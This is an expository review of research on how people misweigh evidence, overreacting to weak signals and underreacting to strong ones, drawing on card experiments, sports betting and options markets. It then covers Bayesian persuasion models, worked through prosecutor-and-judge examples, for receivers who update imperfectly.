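Overinference from weak signals is large in proportion but small in percentage points. Someone who treats a 51% signal as nearly twice as strong as it is ends up one point too high, while someone who discounts a 95% signal by a third ends up seven points too low. A single overinference does little harm, but the error matters more when weak signals keep arriving.

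### The card experiments

In the first test, in March 2021, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online. A computer picked one of two decks with equal probability and drew a single card from it. One deck held mostly diamonds and the other mostly spades, in the same proportion. Participants saw the card's suit and stated the chance that it came from each deck. The decks ranged from almost evenly mixed to about 95% one suit, giving 16 signal strengths. Each deck held 337 or 1,665 cards, so nobody could immediately tell how accurate the signal was. Each person answered 12 questions. Five people picked at random received a bonus of either $100 or $10, and more accurate answers raised their chance of getting $100.

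Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and the average perceived strength of the evidence rose steadily with its true strength, so people were not answering at random. But perceived strength rose too slowly, and people switched from overreacting to underreacting at 64%.

People didn't seem to change their answers just because they had seen a card. Augenblick and colleagues included 72 draws from identical decks, where the card meant nothing, and 96% of the answers were exactly 50%. People also don't seem to misjudge probabilities near one-half in general. The researchers used pairs of decks in which one was close to evenly mixed and the other was lopsided. When the chance of drawing a given card from one of the decks was roughly even, people's answers were not distorted in any consistent way, so people seem to misjudge the signal as a whole.

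Rounding may explain some of the overinference from the weakest signals. If a signal is 50.5% accurate, a person who rounds up to 51% doubles its strength. But rounding cannot easily explain why people overinferred from signals well above that accuracy.

A follow-up in March 2024, with another 500 people, tested whether the result depended on an even prior. Participants chose among two, three or four decks, only one of them green, so the prior probability of the green deck was one-half, one-third or one-quarter. The pattern was stronger, with a γ of 0.61 and a crossing point of 68%. Participants showed very little base-rate neglect, and only after strong signals. Their α was 0.98, compared with 0.43 in the paid experiments that Benjamin pooled.

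The model implies that people whose estimates are rougher should show the pattern more strongly. Augenblick and colleagues could not observe the roughness directly, so they used several substitutes:

- People whose answers implied very different weights from one question to the next showed the pattern much more strongly.
- People showed it more in the early rounds, before they had practised.
- People who scored badly on a three-question test of whether they check their first intuition also showed it more. The weight on a signal should not change with its strength. For each unit of strength, it fell by 0.18 among people who got all three questions right and by 0.48 among those who got all three wrong.
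- People who followed the news less showed it more.
- In the follow-up, people who said they were unsure of their answers showed it more, but that estimate was a little under two standard errors from zero, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

Augenblick and colleagues also let participants buy up to three signals of various strengths. Participants bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, compared with the choices that would have earned them the most. So the same misjudgement also affects which evidence people look for.

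### Basketball fans

Card-deck problems resemble a maths exam, and people may think differently about subjects they know well. In April 2024 Augenblick and colleagues therefore recruited 500 basketball fans and gave them scenes from imaginary games. Each scene began with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters. The fans learned the score and one team's chance of winning, which came from a public calculator based on past games. After reading about each of the next four possessions, they gave a new estimate of that chance.

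Every fan knows that a basket is good news for the team that scores it, but a first-quarter basket is weak evidence about who will win the game, while a fourth-quarter basket is strong evidence. Fans understood that later events matter more but underestimated how much more. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction in the third quarter.

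| Test | k | γ | Accuracy at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card, mirrored decks | 0.88 | 0.76 | 64% |
| One card, decks not mirrored | 0.84 | 0.56 | 66% |
| One card, prior of one-half, one-third or one-quarter | 0.89 | 0.61 | 68% |
| Basketball scenes | 0.40 | 0.41 | 55% |

The last figure follows from the fitted k and γ, which put the crossing point at a strength of 0.21. So 64% is not a fixed threshold for human judgement. In the model, the crossing point rises and falls with the strength people expect, and a single basket is usually weak evidence. The exponent γ also varies. Augenblick and colleagues offer a version of the model in which a signal has several components, a person notices only some of them, and γ is the share noticed. In that version, a more complicated problem should lower γ, as it did when the decks were not mirrored and in the basketball scenes.

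### Betting and share options

Experiments with small bonuses leave open whether people do better when serious money is at stake. Real markets have higher stakes, but nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Ned Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem by using a result that Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published in 2021. A Bayesian changes her mind only when she learns something, so on average her beliefs should move exactly as much as her uncertainty falls.

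For the homeowner with the boiler test, uncertainty is the probability of a crack times the probability of no crack, which starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The test reduces it to 0.075 on average, a fall of 0.015. Movement is the squared change in her belief. Her belief rises 21 points with a probability of 26% or falls 7 points with a probability of 74%, so the average movement is also 0.015. If she treated the test as twice as strong as it is, her average movement would be 0.082, while her apparent uncertainty would fall by only 0.025. Movement that exceeds the fall in uncertainty therefore points to overinference, and movement that is smaller points to underinference. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing what evidence people saw.

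Signals get stronger as an event nears its end, so the model predicts that people's beliefs will move too much early on and too little later. In simulated games, only a person who follows the model switches from too much movement to too little. Someone who always overinfers moves too much throughout, and someone who always underinfers moves too little.

The sports data came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against one another. They cover more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 events in football, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football between 2006 and 2014. In all five sports, the implied probabilities moved too much early in the game and too little later. Augenblick and colleagues also regressed movement on uncertainty reduction across 24 stages of a game. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1 and a constant of zero. The slopes ran from 0.81 in basketball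 to 0.95 in ice hockey, and all the constants were above zero. A typical constant equals the movement in a belief that rises three percentage points and falls back without anyone having learned anything. In basketball, the switch from too much movement to too little came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it came for the fans in the experiment. The results for ice hockey and American football are less secure, because each lost clear statistical significance under one of the other ways the researchers divided up the games.

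The financial data consist of more than 4 million prices of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018, covering 955 expiry dates. An option's payoff depends on the level of the index on a given date, so a set of option prices implies a probability for each range of outcomes. Until about ten trading days before expiry, these probabilities moved more than they should have. After that, uncertainty fell faster than the probabilities moved. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after a correction for investors' dislike of risk.

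These market results fit the model but cannot confirm it alone. Prices depend on who is trading and on their appetite for risk. Base-rate neglect also produces too much movement, and a belief in winning streaks might too. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) estimated many errors together in a laboratory experiment. The most common was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes more of the same likely, and overinference appeared less common after accounting for other distortions. A bettor who believes in streaks would overreact to an early basket. But that belief does not explain why the same market underreacts near the end, and it could do little to affect answers in the card experiments, where each question involved one card.

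### Is the pattern a mistake?

The person in the model judges the strength of evidence poorly but makes good use of that judgment. In the card experiments, her misjudgment is clearly an error because the screen showed the decks' composition. With real news, the strength of the evidence may be unknown to everyone.

*Huge If True* (Graeber, Roth and colleagues, 2026) studies how investors respond to company earnings. An investor who learns that profits beat analysts' forecasts must decide how much to raise her estimate of the company's value, but she is unsure what multiplier to apply to the surprise. The size of the surprise helps her estimate it. If profits beat the forecast by an amount equal to the whole share price, a large multiplier would imply an absurd jump in value, so she concludes that the multiplier is probably small. A Bayesian with this doubt responds strongly to small surprises,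 relative to their size, and weakly to large ones. The more doubt she has, the less she responds on average but the more she responds to small surprises.

To test this, they asked almost 900 Americans with share-trading accounts to forecast how the market would react to earnings at five real companies. About half of them had to read extra text and answer within 40 seconds. This made their forecasts respond about a quarter less to earnings over the whole range, but about a quarter more to earnings close to the analysts' forecast. The pattern was similar in nearly 250,000 real announcements between 1984 and 2023, where the share prices of harder-to-value companies responded less to earnings on average, but more to small surprises.

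If investors in those companies were making mistakes, the companies' share prices should have drifted or reversed more in the following weeks than those of other companies. Graeber and colleagues found no sign of this. So responding strongly to weak news and weakly to strong news does not prove that anyone has made a mistake.

### Accounts that disagree

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber published a related model in 2023, based on a person's doubt that her own answer is the best one, which they call cognitive uncertainty. In their model, as Augenblick and colleagues describe it, a person perceives new information with noise and shifts her answer towards her prior, so she underinfers on average. In Augenblick and colleagues' own model, she shifts her answer towards the belief that a typical signal would produce, which may be farther from the prior than the correct belief is.

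The two models differ only on weak signals, which Enke and Graeber did not include in their version of the card experiment. Results for these signals favour Augenblick and colleagues. In their model too, however, a person who cannot tell a signal's direction shades towards not changing her belief at all. If the boiler engineer tells the homeowner only that the flue pressure is 1.2, and she doesn't know whether that is good or bad, she will probably underinfer, however informative the number is. Augenblick and colleagues also accept that people may ignore some very weak signals.

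Ba and colleagues explain the errors by the number of possibilities a person has to keep in mind. Suppose an asset is either good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. If its price rises, the correct probability that it is good goes from 50% to 70%. Now suppose there are five equally likely types of asset, with chances of 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. After a rise, the correct probability of the best type goes from 20% to only 28%. Ba and colleagues argue that people cannot keep all five types in mind, so they focus on the one the news most resembles, here the best one, and give it too much weight. They then process this simplified picture with noise, which makes them respond too little. The noise matters more when there are two types, so people underreact, while the narrowed attention matters more when there are five, so they overreact.

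In urn experiments with two bags, people underreacted on average. With three bags, a majority of participants overreacted at every signal accuracy tested, and both the share who overreacted and the size of the error grew with the number of bags, up to eleven. A model that included only noise fitted the two-bag results but quickly lost explanatory power with three.

Both accounts can explain why people commonly underreact in laboratories and overreact in financial markets, since most laboratory problems have two possible states and strong signals, while investors face many possible outcomes and mostly weak news. Market data alone cannot separate the two explanations, but the experiments show that overreaction requires neither many outcomes nor weak signals. Card players overinferred from weak signals when there were only two decks, and Ba's subjects overreacted when there were three bags,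 even to signals strong enough to make people underreact when there were two. Ba and colleagues also find less overreaction as signals become more accurate, so the two accounts are consistent about the effect of strength.

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted to signals when judging the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when revising forecasts of future outcomes. They attribute most of the gap to people using different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. The finding challenges explanations in which each signal has a single perceived strength, because one strength could not produce opposite errors. Augenblick and colleagues limit their claims to judgements about underlying states, although they suggest that their model might extend to forecasts.

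Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, try to explain behavior in both tasks with one mechanism. A signal's strength usually depends on several features of a problem, and people give each feature limited attention. People start from the value that past experience suggests for a feature and adjust it only part of the way to the true value. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they neglect several, the errors can interact and this pattern may not hold.

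An earlier presentation of the work, Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, gives an example. Participants see a company's monthly profits and judge whether it is a good or a bad company. Two features matter: the size of the latest surprise, e, measured in standard deviations, and the persistence of profits from month to month, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1. If the two kinds of company differ by one standard deviation in long-run profit, the strength of a good surprise as evidence is

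(1 − ρ) × e + (1 − ρ)² / 2

When profits are highly persistent, a good month is only weak evidence about which kind of company it is, because the boost may be left over from one lucky event. Participants who made this judgement appeared to ignore persistence completely, behaving as if it were always about 0.6. Suppose the true value is 0.9 and a participant registers the surprise correctly. She perceives a small surprise of 0.2 as having a strength of 0.16 when its true strength is 0.03, and a large surprise of 2 as having a strength of 0.88 when its true strength is 0.21. She overreacts to both, and her error is larger for the stronger signal. Under the formula of Augenblick and colleagues, with their estimates from the cards, she would overestimate the strength of the weaker signal by about 0.03 and that of the stronger one by about 0.06.

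Persistence makes a signal weaker for judging the company but stronger for forecasting its profits, because when profits are persistent, this month's surprise is a good guide to next month's. Participants who made forecasts paid some attention to persistence and behaved as if it were normally around 0.9. When Bastianello and Imas asked people which familiar situations came to mind, judging the company reminded them of coin tosses, while forecasting reminded them of firms' profits. This would explain why the two tasks produce opposite errors even if people use the same mental process for both.

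Bastianello and Imas also changed people's errors by directing their attention. They asked some participants extra questions about persistence and had them describe a lasting process and a passing one from their own lives. Those participants accounted for persistence more accurately but became less sensitive to the size of the surprise.

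## Is a person who misweighs evidence easier to persuade?

Unlike the researchers who ran the urn and card experiments, a persuader may have a lot to gain from people's mistakes, and he can choose his evidence with those mistakes in mind. Some mistakes make his job easier and others make it harder, and the same mistake can help one persuader and hurt another. Persuasion also works surprisingly well on people who make no mistakes, so the effect of a mistake has to be measured against how well persuasion works on them.

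### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds. American prosecutors are in roughly this position, since the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that they must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused.

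If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so he will produce incriminating reports on all 30 guilty defendants and on 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who reads such a report works out correctly that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. If she didn't, he could make the investigation very slightly more accurate.)

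The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Bayes' rule requires her beliefs to average 30% over all the reports she might receive, but the prosecutor cares only about whether each belief reaches 50%, the point at which she convicts. A report that made her 90% sure of guilt would raise her belief 40 points more than he needs, and because the average is fixed, he could get fewer convictions from other reports. A report that left her at 20% would also reduce convictions, because she acquits at 20% just as she does at zero. He therefore designs the investigation so that her belief is always either zero or exactly 50%.

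Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that persuasion problems in general share two features. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. When she takes an action he likes better, she is usually indifferent between it and another action.

### Finding the best evidence

The prosecutor's problem can be solved with a graph, and the same method works for other persuaders. The graph has the judge's belief in guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. His payoff is 0 when that belief is below 50% and 1 when it is 50% or higher, so the graph is a single step.

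Any investigation splits the judge's 30% belief into several possible beliefs that average 30%. If there are two, the prosecutor can mark both on the graph and join them with a straight line, and the line's height at 30% is his average payoff. The best line for him runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge is certain of innocence, to the top of the step at 50%. Its height at 30% is 0.6, which is the conviction rate.

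For a payoff graph of any shape, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's highest expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had earlier called this curve the concavification of the graph. If the curve is above the graph at the prior, the sender gains from persuasion and should aim for the beliefs where the curve touches the graph. He can then work backwards from those beliefs to the evidence that would produce them. For example, the chance that an innocent defendant gets an incriminating report is the probability of innocence after the report (0.5), times the overall probability of the report (0.6), divided by the prior probability of innocence (0.7), which is 3/7.

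The same method shows that a persuader does best to reveal nothing if his payoff graph bends downwards throughout, and to reveal everything if it bends upwards throughout.

### Allowing for a judge who makes mistakes

De Clippel and Zhang, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022, let the judge use a rule other than Bayes'. They noticed that for many rules, an outsider can predict the judge's belief from her prior and the Bayesian posterior alone, without knowing anything else about the investigation. The function that turns one into the other is the distortion function. Linear underreaction already has this form, as an average of the prior (weight χ) and the Bayesian posterior. Under Grether's rule, with two states, the function is

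log odds of judge's belief = β × log odds of Bayesian posterior + (α − β) × log odds of prior

Concavification still works for these rules because the judge's mistakes do not change what the prosecutor can do with evidence. The correct (Bayesian) probabilities of guilt after each report must still average 30%. He therefore plots his payoff from the verdict she will actually give against the correct probability, and draws the same curve over the result. The step in his payoff moves from 50% to the correct probability at which she believes guilt is 50% likely.

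A rule has a distortion function only if the judge's belief depends only on the prior and the relative likelihood of the report across states. Her belief must therefore stay the same if the report is renamed, if the other reports she might have received change, or if this report becomes rarer in every state by the same factor. Bayes' rule, Grether's rule and linear underreaction all satisfy this condition. The condition also holds for people who update correctly but look mistaken to the sender because they started from a different prior or because they give too much weight to small probabilities when they decide what to do.

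People who trust rare signals less do not have a distortion function, because the condition for having one rules out any effect of rarity. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message from a sibling who seldom texts. If their account is right about most people, calculations that use a distortion function only approximate how real audiences behave.

De Clippel and Zhang give several other exceptions:

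- A judge may read two copies of the same laboratory report and count them as independent. The second copy leaves the Bayesian posterior unchanged but moves her belief, so the posterior cannot predict what she will think.
- She may update on each part of a report separately and average the answers.
- She may stop paying attention when an investigation could have ended in too many different ways.
- She may sometimes mistake a report that contradicts her opinion for one that supports it, so that the same report leads to two different beliefs.

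### How often the misweighing judge convicts

Suppose the judge overinfers, with β = 2, and weights her prior correctly. Her prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, so she convicts when she thinks the report has a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3. Because she squares the true ratio, a true ratio of 1.53 is enough. The prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 1/1.53, or 65%, of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts the 30 who are guilty and 46 who are innocent, a conviction rate of 76%.

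A judge who underinfers with β = 0.5 takes the square root of the true likelihood ratio, so the prosecutor needs a true ratio of 5.4. The prosecutor can then incriminate only 13 of the 70 innocent defendants (18%), and the conviction rate falls to 43%.

If the judge instead reads the report correctly but underweights the base rate, with α = 0.5, her prior odds rise from 3/7 (0.43) to 0.65, as if she had started at 40% instead of 30%. She then needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.53 to convict, and she convicts 76% of defendants. This is the same rate as when she overweights the report with β = 2, so the prosecutor gains equally from either error.

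In general, the prosecutor can incriminate a share of innocent defendants equal to their prior odds of guilt to the power α/β. Kobayashi gives the resulting conviction rate for any prior p below 50%:

conviction rate = p + (1 − p) × (p / (1 − p))^(α/β)

Only the ratio of the two exponents affects how often the prosecutor wins a conviction. A judge with α and β both at 0.5 has the wrong belief after almost every report, but the prosecutor still gets her to convict 60% of the time, the same as a judge who makes no mistakes. Equal discounts move her beliefs towards 50% but never past it, and she changes her verdict at 50%. The result would not hold if her verdict changed at a different threshold.

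| Judge | Correct probability of guilt at which she starts to convict | Innocent defendants convicted, out of 70 | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| β = 2 | 40% | 46 | 76 |
| β = 0.5 | 70% | 13 | 43 |
| α = 0.5 | 40% | 46 | 76 |
| α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| χ = 0.3 | 59% | 21 | 51 |
| χ = 5/7 | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| χ = 0.8 | none | 0 | 0 |

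The table counts verdicts from the prosecutor's side. How much the judge's own accuracy suffers is a separate calculation.

It is unclear from the measured weights whether an ordinary person is easier to persuade than a perfect reasoner. Benjamin's averages for paid subjects are 0.86 on a single signal and 0.43 on the prior. The prior gets half the weight of the signal, which gives a conviction rate of 76%. People with these weights underinfer, but they are still easier to persuade because they neglect the prior even more. In experiments that showed signals one after another, the averages were 0.53 on the evidence and 0.88 on the prior. Those weights give a conviction rate of 47%, lower than for a perfect reasoner.

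Augenblick and colleagues found that people overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones, so the answer depends on how far the judge's belief has to move. Their formula depends only on a signal's true strength, so with two states it also gives a distortion function, provided that the judge's idea of a typical signal stays fixed. With the estimates from their first card experiment, a judge who starts with a 30% belief in guilt needs fairly strong evidence, takes it for weaker than it is, and convicts 57% of defendants, compared with 60% for a correct updater. A judge who starts at 45% needs only weak evidence, takes it for stronger than it is, and convicts 93% instead of 90%. The two effects cancel at a prior of about 36%. This error therefore makes people slightly easier to persuade when they are nearly convinced and slightly harder when they are not.

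### When no evidence is enough

Linear underreaction has a more drastic effect. The judge's belief reaches 50% only if the correct probability of guilt is at least

30% + 20% / (1 − χ)

With χ = 0.3 the required probability is 59%, and she convicts 51% of defendants. The required probability rises with χ and reaches 100% at χ = 5/7. She then convicts only on complete proof, so the best the prosecutor can do is reveal the truth and win 30% of his cases. If χ is any higher, the conviction rate drops to zero. When χ is 0.8, for example, proof of guilt raises her belief only to 44%, so she acquits. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this cutoff for any prior and threshold.

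Under Grether's rule, the conviction rate never drops suddenly to zero. It falls gradually towards 30% as β falls, but never below, because proof is always enough to persuade the judge, as it was for the homeowner who saw the crack. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to try persuasion at all. A judge with β = 0.1 and a judge with χ = 0.8 might both seem stubborn after ordinary evidence, but the prosecutor can still win every case against a guilty defendant with the first judge and can't win any case with the second.

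Linear underreaction pulls the judge's belief towards her own prior, but De Clippel and Zhang also consider people whose beliefs are pulled towards some other fixed opinion, as when customers are loyal to a brand or suspicious of it. Suppose the judge gives a weight of 0.3 to the opinion that defendants are 80% likely to be guilty, and 0.7 to the Bayesian posterior. The prosecutor then needs to raise the correct probability of guilt only to 37%, and she convicts 81% of defendants. If the fixed opinion is instead that defendants are always innocent, he needs to raise it to 71%, and she convicts 42%.

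If the judge puts a weight of 0.4 on the 80% opinion, an investigation that turns up nothing useful is enough to make her convict every defendant, because it moves her belief to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. Her belief would have stayed at 30% if nobody had approached her. De Clippel and Zhang therefore compare the sender's best payoff with what he would get by staying silent, which in the standard model is the same as what he would get by presenting worthless evidence. Base-rate neglect has a similar but smaller effect, since a worthless report moves a judge with α = 0.5 from 30% to 40%. Kobayashi shows that a persuader who can present evidence in stages can use this drift to do even better.

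### The most and least persuadable receivers

A persuader does worst with someone who never changes her mind and, according to de Clippel and Zhang, best with someone who believes whatever she hears without asking how the evidence came about. A prosecutor would win every case before such a judge by telling her that each defendant was guilty.

A judge who neglects correlation counts two copies of one report as independent evidence, so she responds as she would to a single report with β = 2. Three copies have the effect of β = 3. With enough well-chosen pieces of evidence, the sender can get nearly everything he wants.

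These extremes suggest a scale from hardest to easiest to persuade, with the correct updater somewhere in the middle. The judge's table, with conviction rates from zero to 76%, seems to support such a scale, but only for one persuader with one aim.

### The manager and Abe

In De Clippel and Zhang's counterexample, a manager decides whether to launch a new venture and, if so, whether Abe or Bob will run it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and Abe gathers the evidence. If the manager picks Abe, he gains 1 from a good venture and loses 2 on a bad one. He gets nothing if she picks Bob or drops the venture. Her interests match Abe's when she picks him, so she is willing to launch with him once the chance of a good venture reaches two-thirds. Gains and losses are both larger under Bob, and she prefers him if the chance is above 80%.

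Abe would like to reveal the truth, because he wants to run good ventures and avoid bad ones. But if the manager were sure the venture was good, she would give it to Bob. With a manager who follows Bayes' rule, the best Abe can do is arrange evidence that leaves her either certain the venture is bad or exactly 80% sure it is good. Out of 80 ventures, 40 are good and 40 are bad. She gives him all 40 good ones and 10 bad ones. He gains 40 and loses 20, an average gain of 1/4 across all 80 ventures.

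Now suppose the manager underreacts, with χ = 0.1. When the evidence justifies a belief of 83%, she believes 80% and still picks Abe. He can therefore use a more accurate test that gives him the same 40 good ventures and only 8 bad ones. He gains 40 and loses 16, for an average of 3/10. Her underreaction helps him because he can give her more accurate information without losing the job.

Abe does better still if the manager is more stubborn, up to a point. At χ = 0.4 he can reveal everything and get 1/2, because even proof that the venture is good raises her belief only to 80%. Once χ exceeds two-thirds, proof leaves her below the two-thirds belief she needs to go ahead with anybody, and he gets nothing. Abe's ideal manager is therefore somewhat stubborn, while the prosecutor would always choose a perfect reasoner over a judge with any degree of linear underreaction.

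### Why no general ranking exists

Abe's case is an example of a general result. De Clippel and Zhang say that a sender unambiguously prefers Ann to Beth if he does at least as well with Ann in every possible problem, whatever actions are available and whatever each side wants. They prove that he unambiguously prefers neither if the two women use different updating rules and each rule's distortion function always turns different Bayesian posteriors into different beliefs. Bayes' rule also meets this condition, since its distortion function leaves the posterior unchanged. So no error of this kind makes people easier or harder to persuade in general.

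The proof uses the fact that two receivers can hold the same belief when the true probabilities differ. When the Bayesian manager is 80% sure that the venture is good, the true chance is 80%, but when the manager with χ = 0.1 is 80% sure, it is 83%. De Clippel and Zhang construct a case in which the receiver takes an action only if her belief is exactly 80%, because at any other belief at least one of her other options looks better to her.

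Suppose the sender gains 1 from this action if the venture is good and loses 4.5 if it is bad. When the Bayesian takes it, the sender expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5, a loss of 0.1, so he does best to avoid the action and gets 0. When the underreacting manager takes it, he expects a gain of 0.08, so he prefers her. Now suppose he gains 1 if the venture is bad and loses 0.22 if it is good. He then expects a gain of 0.02 with the Bayesian and a loss of 0.02 with the other manager, so his preference is reversed. The same construction works for any two rules that meet the condition. If one receiver can't reach a certain belief, a sender who needs her to hold that belief will prefer the other.

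The theorem does not cover the two extreme receivers. Someone who never updates has a distortion function that turns every posterior into her prior, and someone who believes whatever she hears has no distortion function. People who neglect correlation also have no distortion function. A sender who can present several pieces of evidence does at least as well with these people as with a correct updater in every problem.

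Real persuaders seldom face someone who takes an action at one exact belief and no other, so the theorem is little guide to how often an error helps a persuader in practice. It does show that people who reason badly are not necessarily easier to persuade, and Abe's case shows that ordinary incentives can be enough to make the ranking fail.

### What can be ranked

Unlike Abe, the prosecutor cares only about what the receiver does. A conviction is worth the same to him whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so he doesn't care what the correct probability of guilt is when the judge convicts. Many salespeople and campaigners are in the same position. De Clippel and Zhang show that some rankings are possible for persuaders like this, whose payoff does not depend on the state.

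*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows exactly which beliefs a receiver who underreacts linearly can reach after one round of evidence. Her beliefs must average to her prior, and the probability she gives each state can't fall below χ times its prior probability. If a judge starts out 30% sure of guilt and χ = 0.3, she can't put guilt below 9% or innocence below 21%, so her belief in guilt stays between 9% and 79%. With χ = 0.5 it stays between 15% and 65%. A prosecutor can therefore produce any set of beliefs at χ = 0.3 that he can produce at χ = 0.5, and usually others as well. Every persuader who cares only about the receiver's action does at least as well when χ is smaller, and best when the receiver updates correctly, so linear underreaction does protect people from this kind of persuader.

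Overinference raised the conviction rate, but a person who overinfers is not always easier to persuade. Suppose another prosecutor needs the judge to be certain of guilt, because only then will she impose the longest sentence. He also has to keep her belief from falling below 10%, because she would then release the man's accomplices too. If she follows Bayes' rule, he can bring her to certainty in 22% of cases and leave her at 10% in the rest. If β = 2, proof of guilt still makes her certain, as it would anyone, but bad news counts double, so a report that should take her to 18% takes her to 10%. The bad news therefore has to be milder, and since the correct probabilities still have to average 30%, he can produce proof in only 15% of cases.

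The errors that help a persuader therefore depend on what he needs people to believe. If he wants to shift their beliefs moderately and doesn't mind how they take disappointing news, as in the original case, he benefits from overinference and base-rate neglect. If he needs to make them certain while keeping them from becoming too pessimistic, overinference can hurt him.

### Why a recommendation may not be enough

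Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when a person updates correctly, a persuader can replace any investigation with one that ends in a recommended action, such as "convict" or "acquit", and get the same outcome. Suppose two different reports would each lead a judge to convict. If the prosecutor replaces both with the single report "convict", the judge's new belief is an average of the two old ones. Convicting was the best choice at both beliefs, so it is also the best choice at the average.

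De Clippel and Zhang found that this can fail when the receiver misweighs evidence and there are at least three states. For example, a patient has one of three conditions, A, B or C, each equally likely. An operation cures A and B but is useless for C, and she will agree to it only if she thinks the chance of C is below 25%. The doctor wants her to have it, and he uses a test that reads "not B" if she has A and "not A" if she has B. If she has C, it gives one of those readings at random. After either reading, the correct probability of C is still one-third, so a patient who follows Bayes' rule will refuse the operation.

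Now suppose the patient overinfers with β = 2. After "not B", the likelihoods of the reading under A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.5. She squares them to get 1, 0 and 0.25, and concludes that she has an 80% chance of having A and a 20% chance of having C. After "not A", she puts B at 80% and C at 20%. So she agrees to the operation whichever reading she gets. But if the doctor merges the two readings into a recommendation to operate, she hears the same recommendation whatever her condition is. She learns nothing from it, so she leaves the probability of C at one-third and refuses.

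The doctor has persuaded her by giving her details that have no bearing on her decision. No recommendation could do the same, because her error is in how she responds to the details. With only two states, recommendations are enough under any rule where stronger evidence of guilt always produces a stronger belief in guilt, which is why the prosecutor needed only two reports. With three or more states, recommendations are always enough for a receiver with linear underreaction, and for one who neglects base rates but has β = 1. For any other value of β, de Clippel and Zhang show that in some problems the sender can achieve results with detailed evidence that he cannot achieve with a recommendation. Even then, he never needs more possible reports than there are states.

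## Does misweighing evidence leave the persuaded person worse off?

A prosecutor who wins more convictions does not necessarily harm the judge. The judge wants correct verdicts, so the harm to her depends on how many innocent people she convicts and how many guilty people she acquits. Some errors in weighing evidence leave her much worse off than if she had never met the prosecutor, while others make her more accurate than a judge who weighs evidence perfectly.

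### Why a correct updater cannot lose

Pan and colleagues restate the standard argument that persuasion never harms someone who follows Bayes' rule. She can always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done without it, so she switches only when another action is better at the correct probability. She therefore does at least as well after every report, and so on average, as she would have by sticking to her original choice.

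The argument doesn't imply that the judge gains anything. Without a prosecutor, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With the prosecutor's best investigation, she correctly acquits 40 innocent defendants and convicts the other 60, 30 of whom are guilty. She is right 70 times again, because his evidence is only just strong enough to make her convict.

If the persuaded person misweighs evidence, the action that looks best to her may be worse than her original choice. The judge with β = 2 starts to convict when the correct probability of guilt is only 40%. She convicts 30 guilty defendants and 46 innocent ones, so she gets 54 verdicts right, 16 fewer than if she had refused to hear the prosecutor. The prosecutor has manipulated her by the definition used here.

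### The judge's verdicts

A prosecutor who knows the judge's updating rule gives her just enough evidence to convict. Her accuracy therefore depends on how high the correct probability of guilt is at that point. If it is below 50%, she does worse than with no persuasion, and if it is above 50%, she does better. Under Grether's rule, with a prior p below 50%, her share of correct verdicts is

1 − (1 − p) × (p / (1 − p))^(α/β)

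With β = 0.5, the correct probability has to reach 70% before she convicts. The prosecutor can get only 13 innocent defendants convicted, and she is right in 87% of cases. Her verdicts are more accurate than a perfect reasoner's because she underweights evidence, which forces the prosecutor to bring her better evidence.

| Judge | Guilty convicted, out of 30 | Innocent convicted, out of 70 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
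|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Bayes' rule | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| β = 2 | 30 | 46 | 54 |
| α = 0.5 | 30 | 46 | 54 |
| β = 0.5 | 30 | 13 | 87 |
| α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| χ = 0.3 | 30 | 21 | 79 |
| χ = 5/7 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| χ = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

These are calculations from the published updating formulas, not results from experiments with real judges. Linear underreaction has the most abrupt effect. The judge's accuracy rises with χ until it reaches 100% at 5/7, where only proof persuades her, and drops back to 70% at any higher χ.

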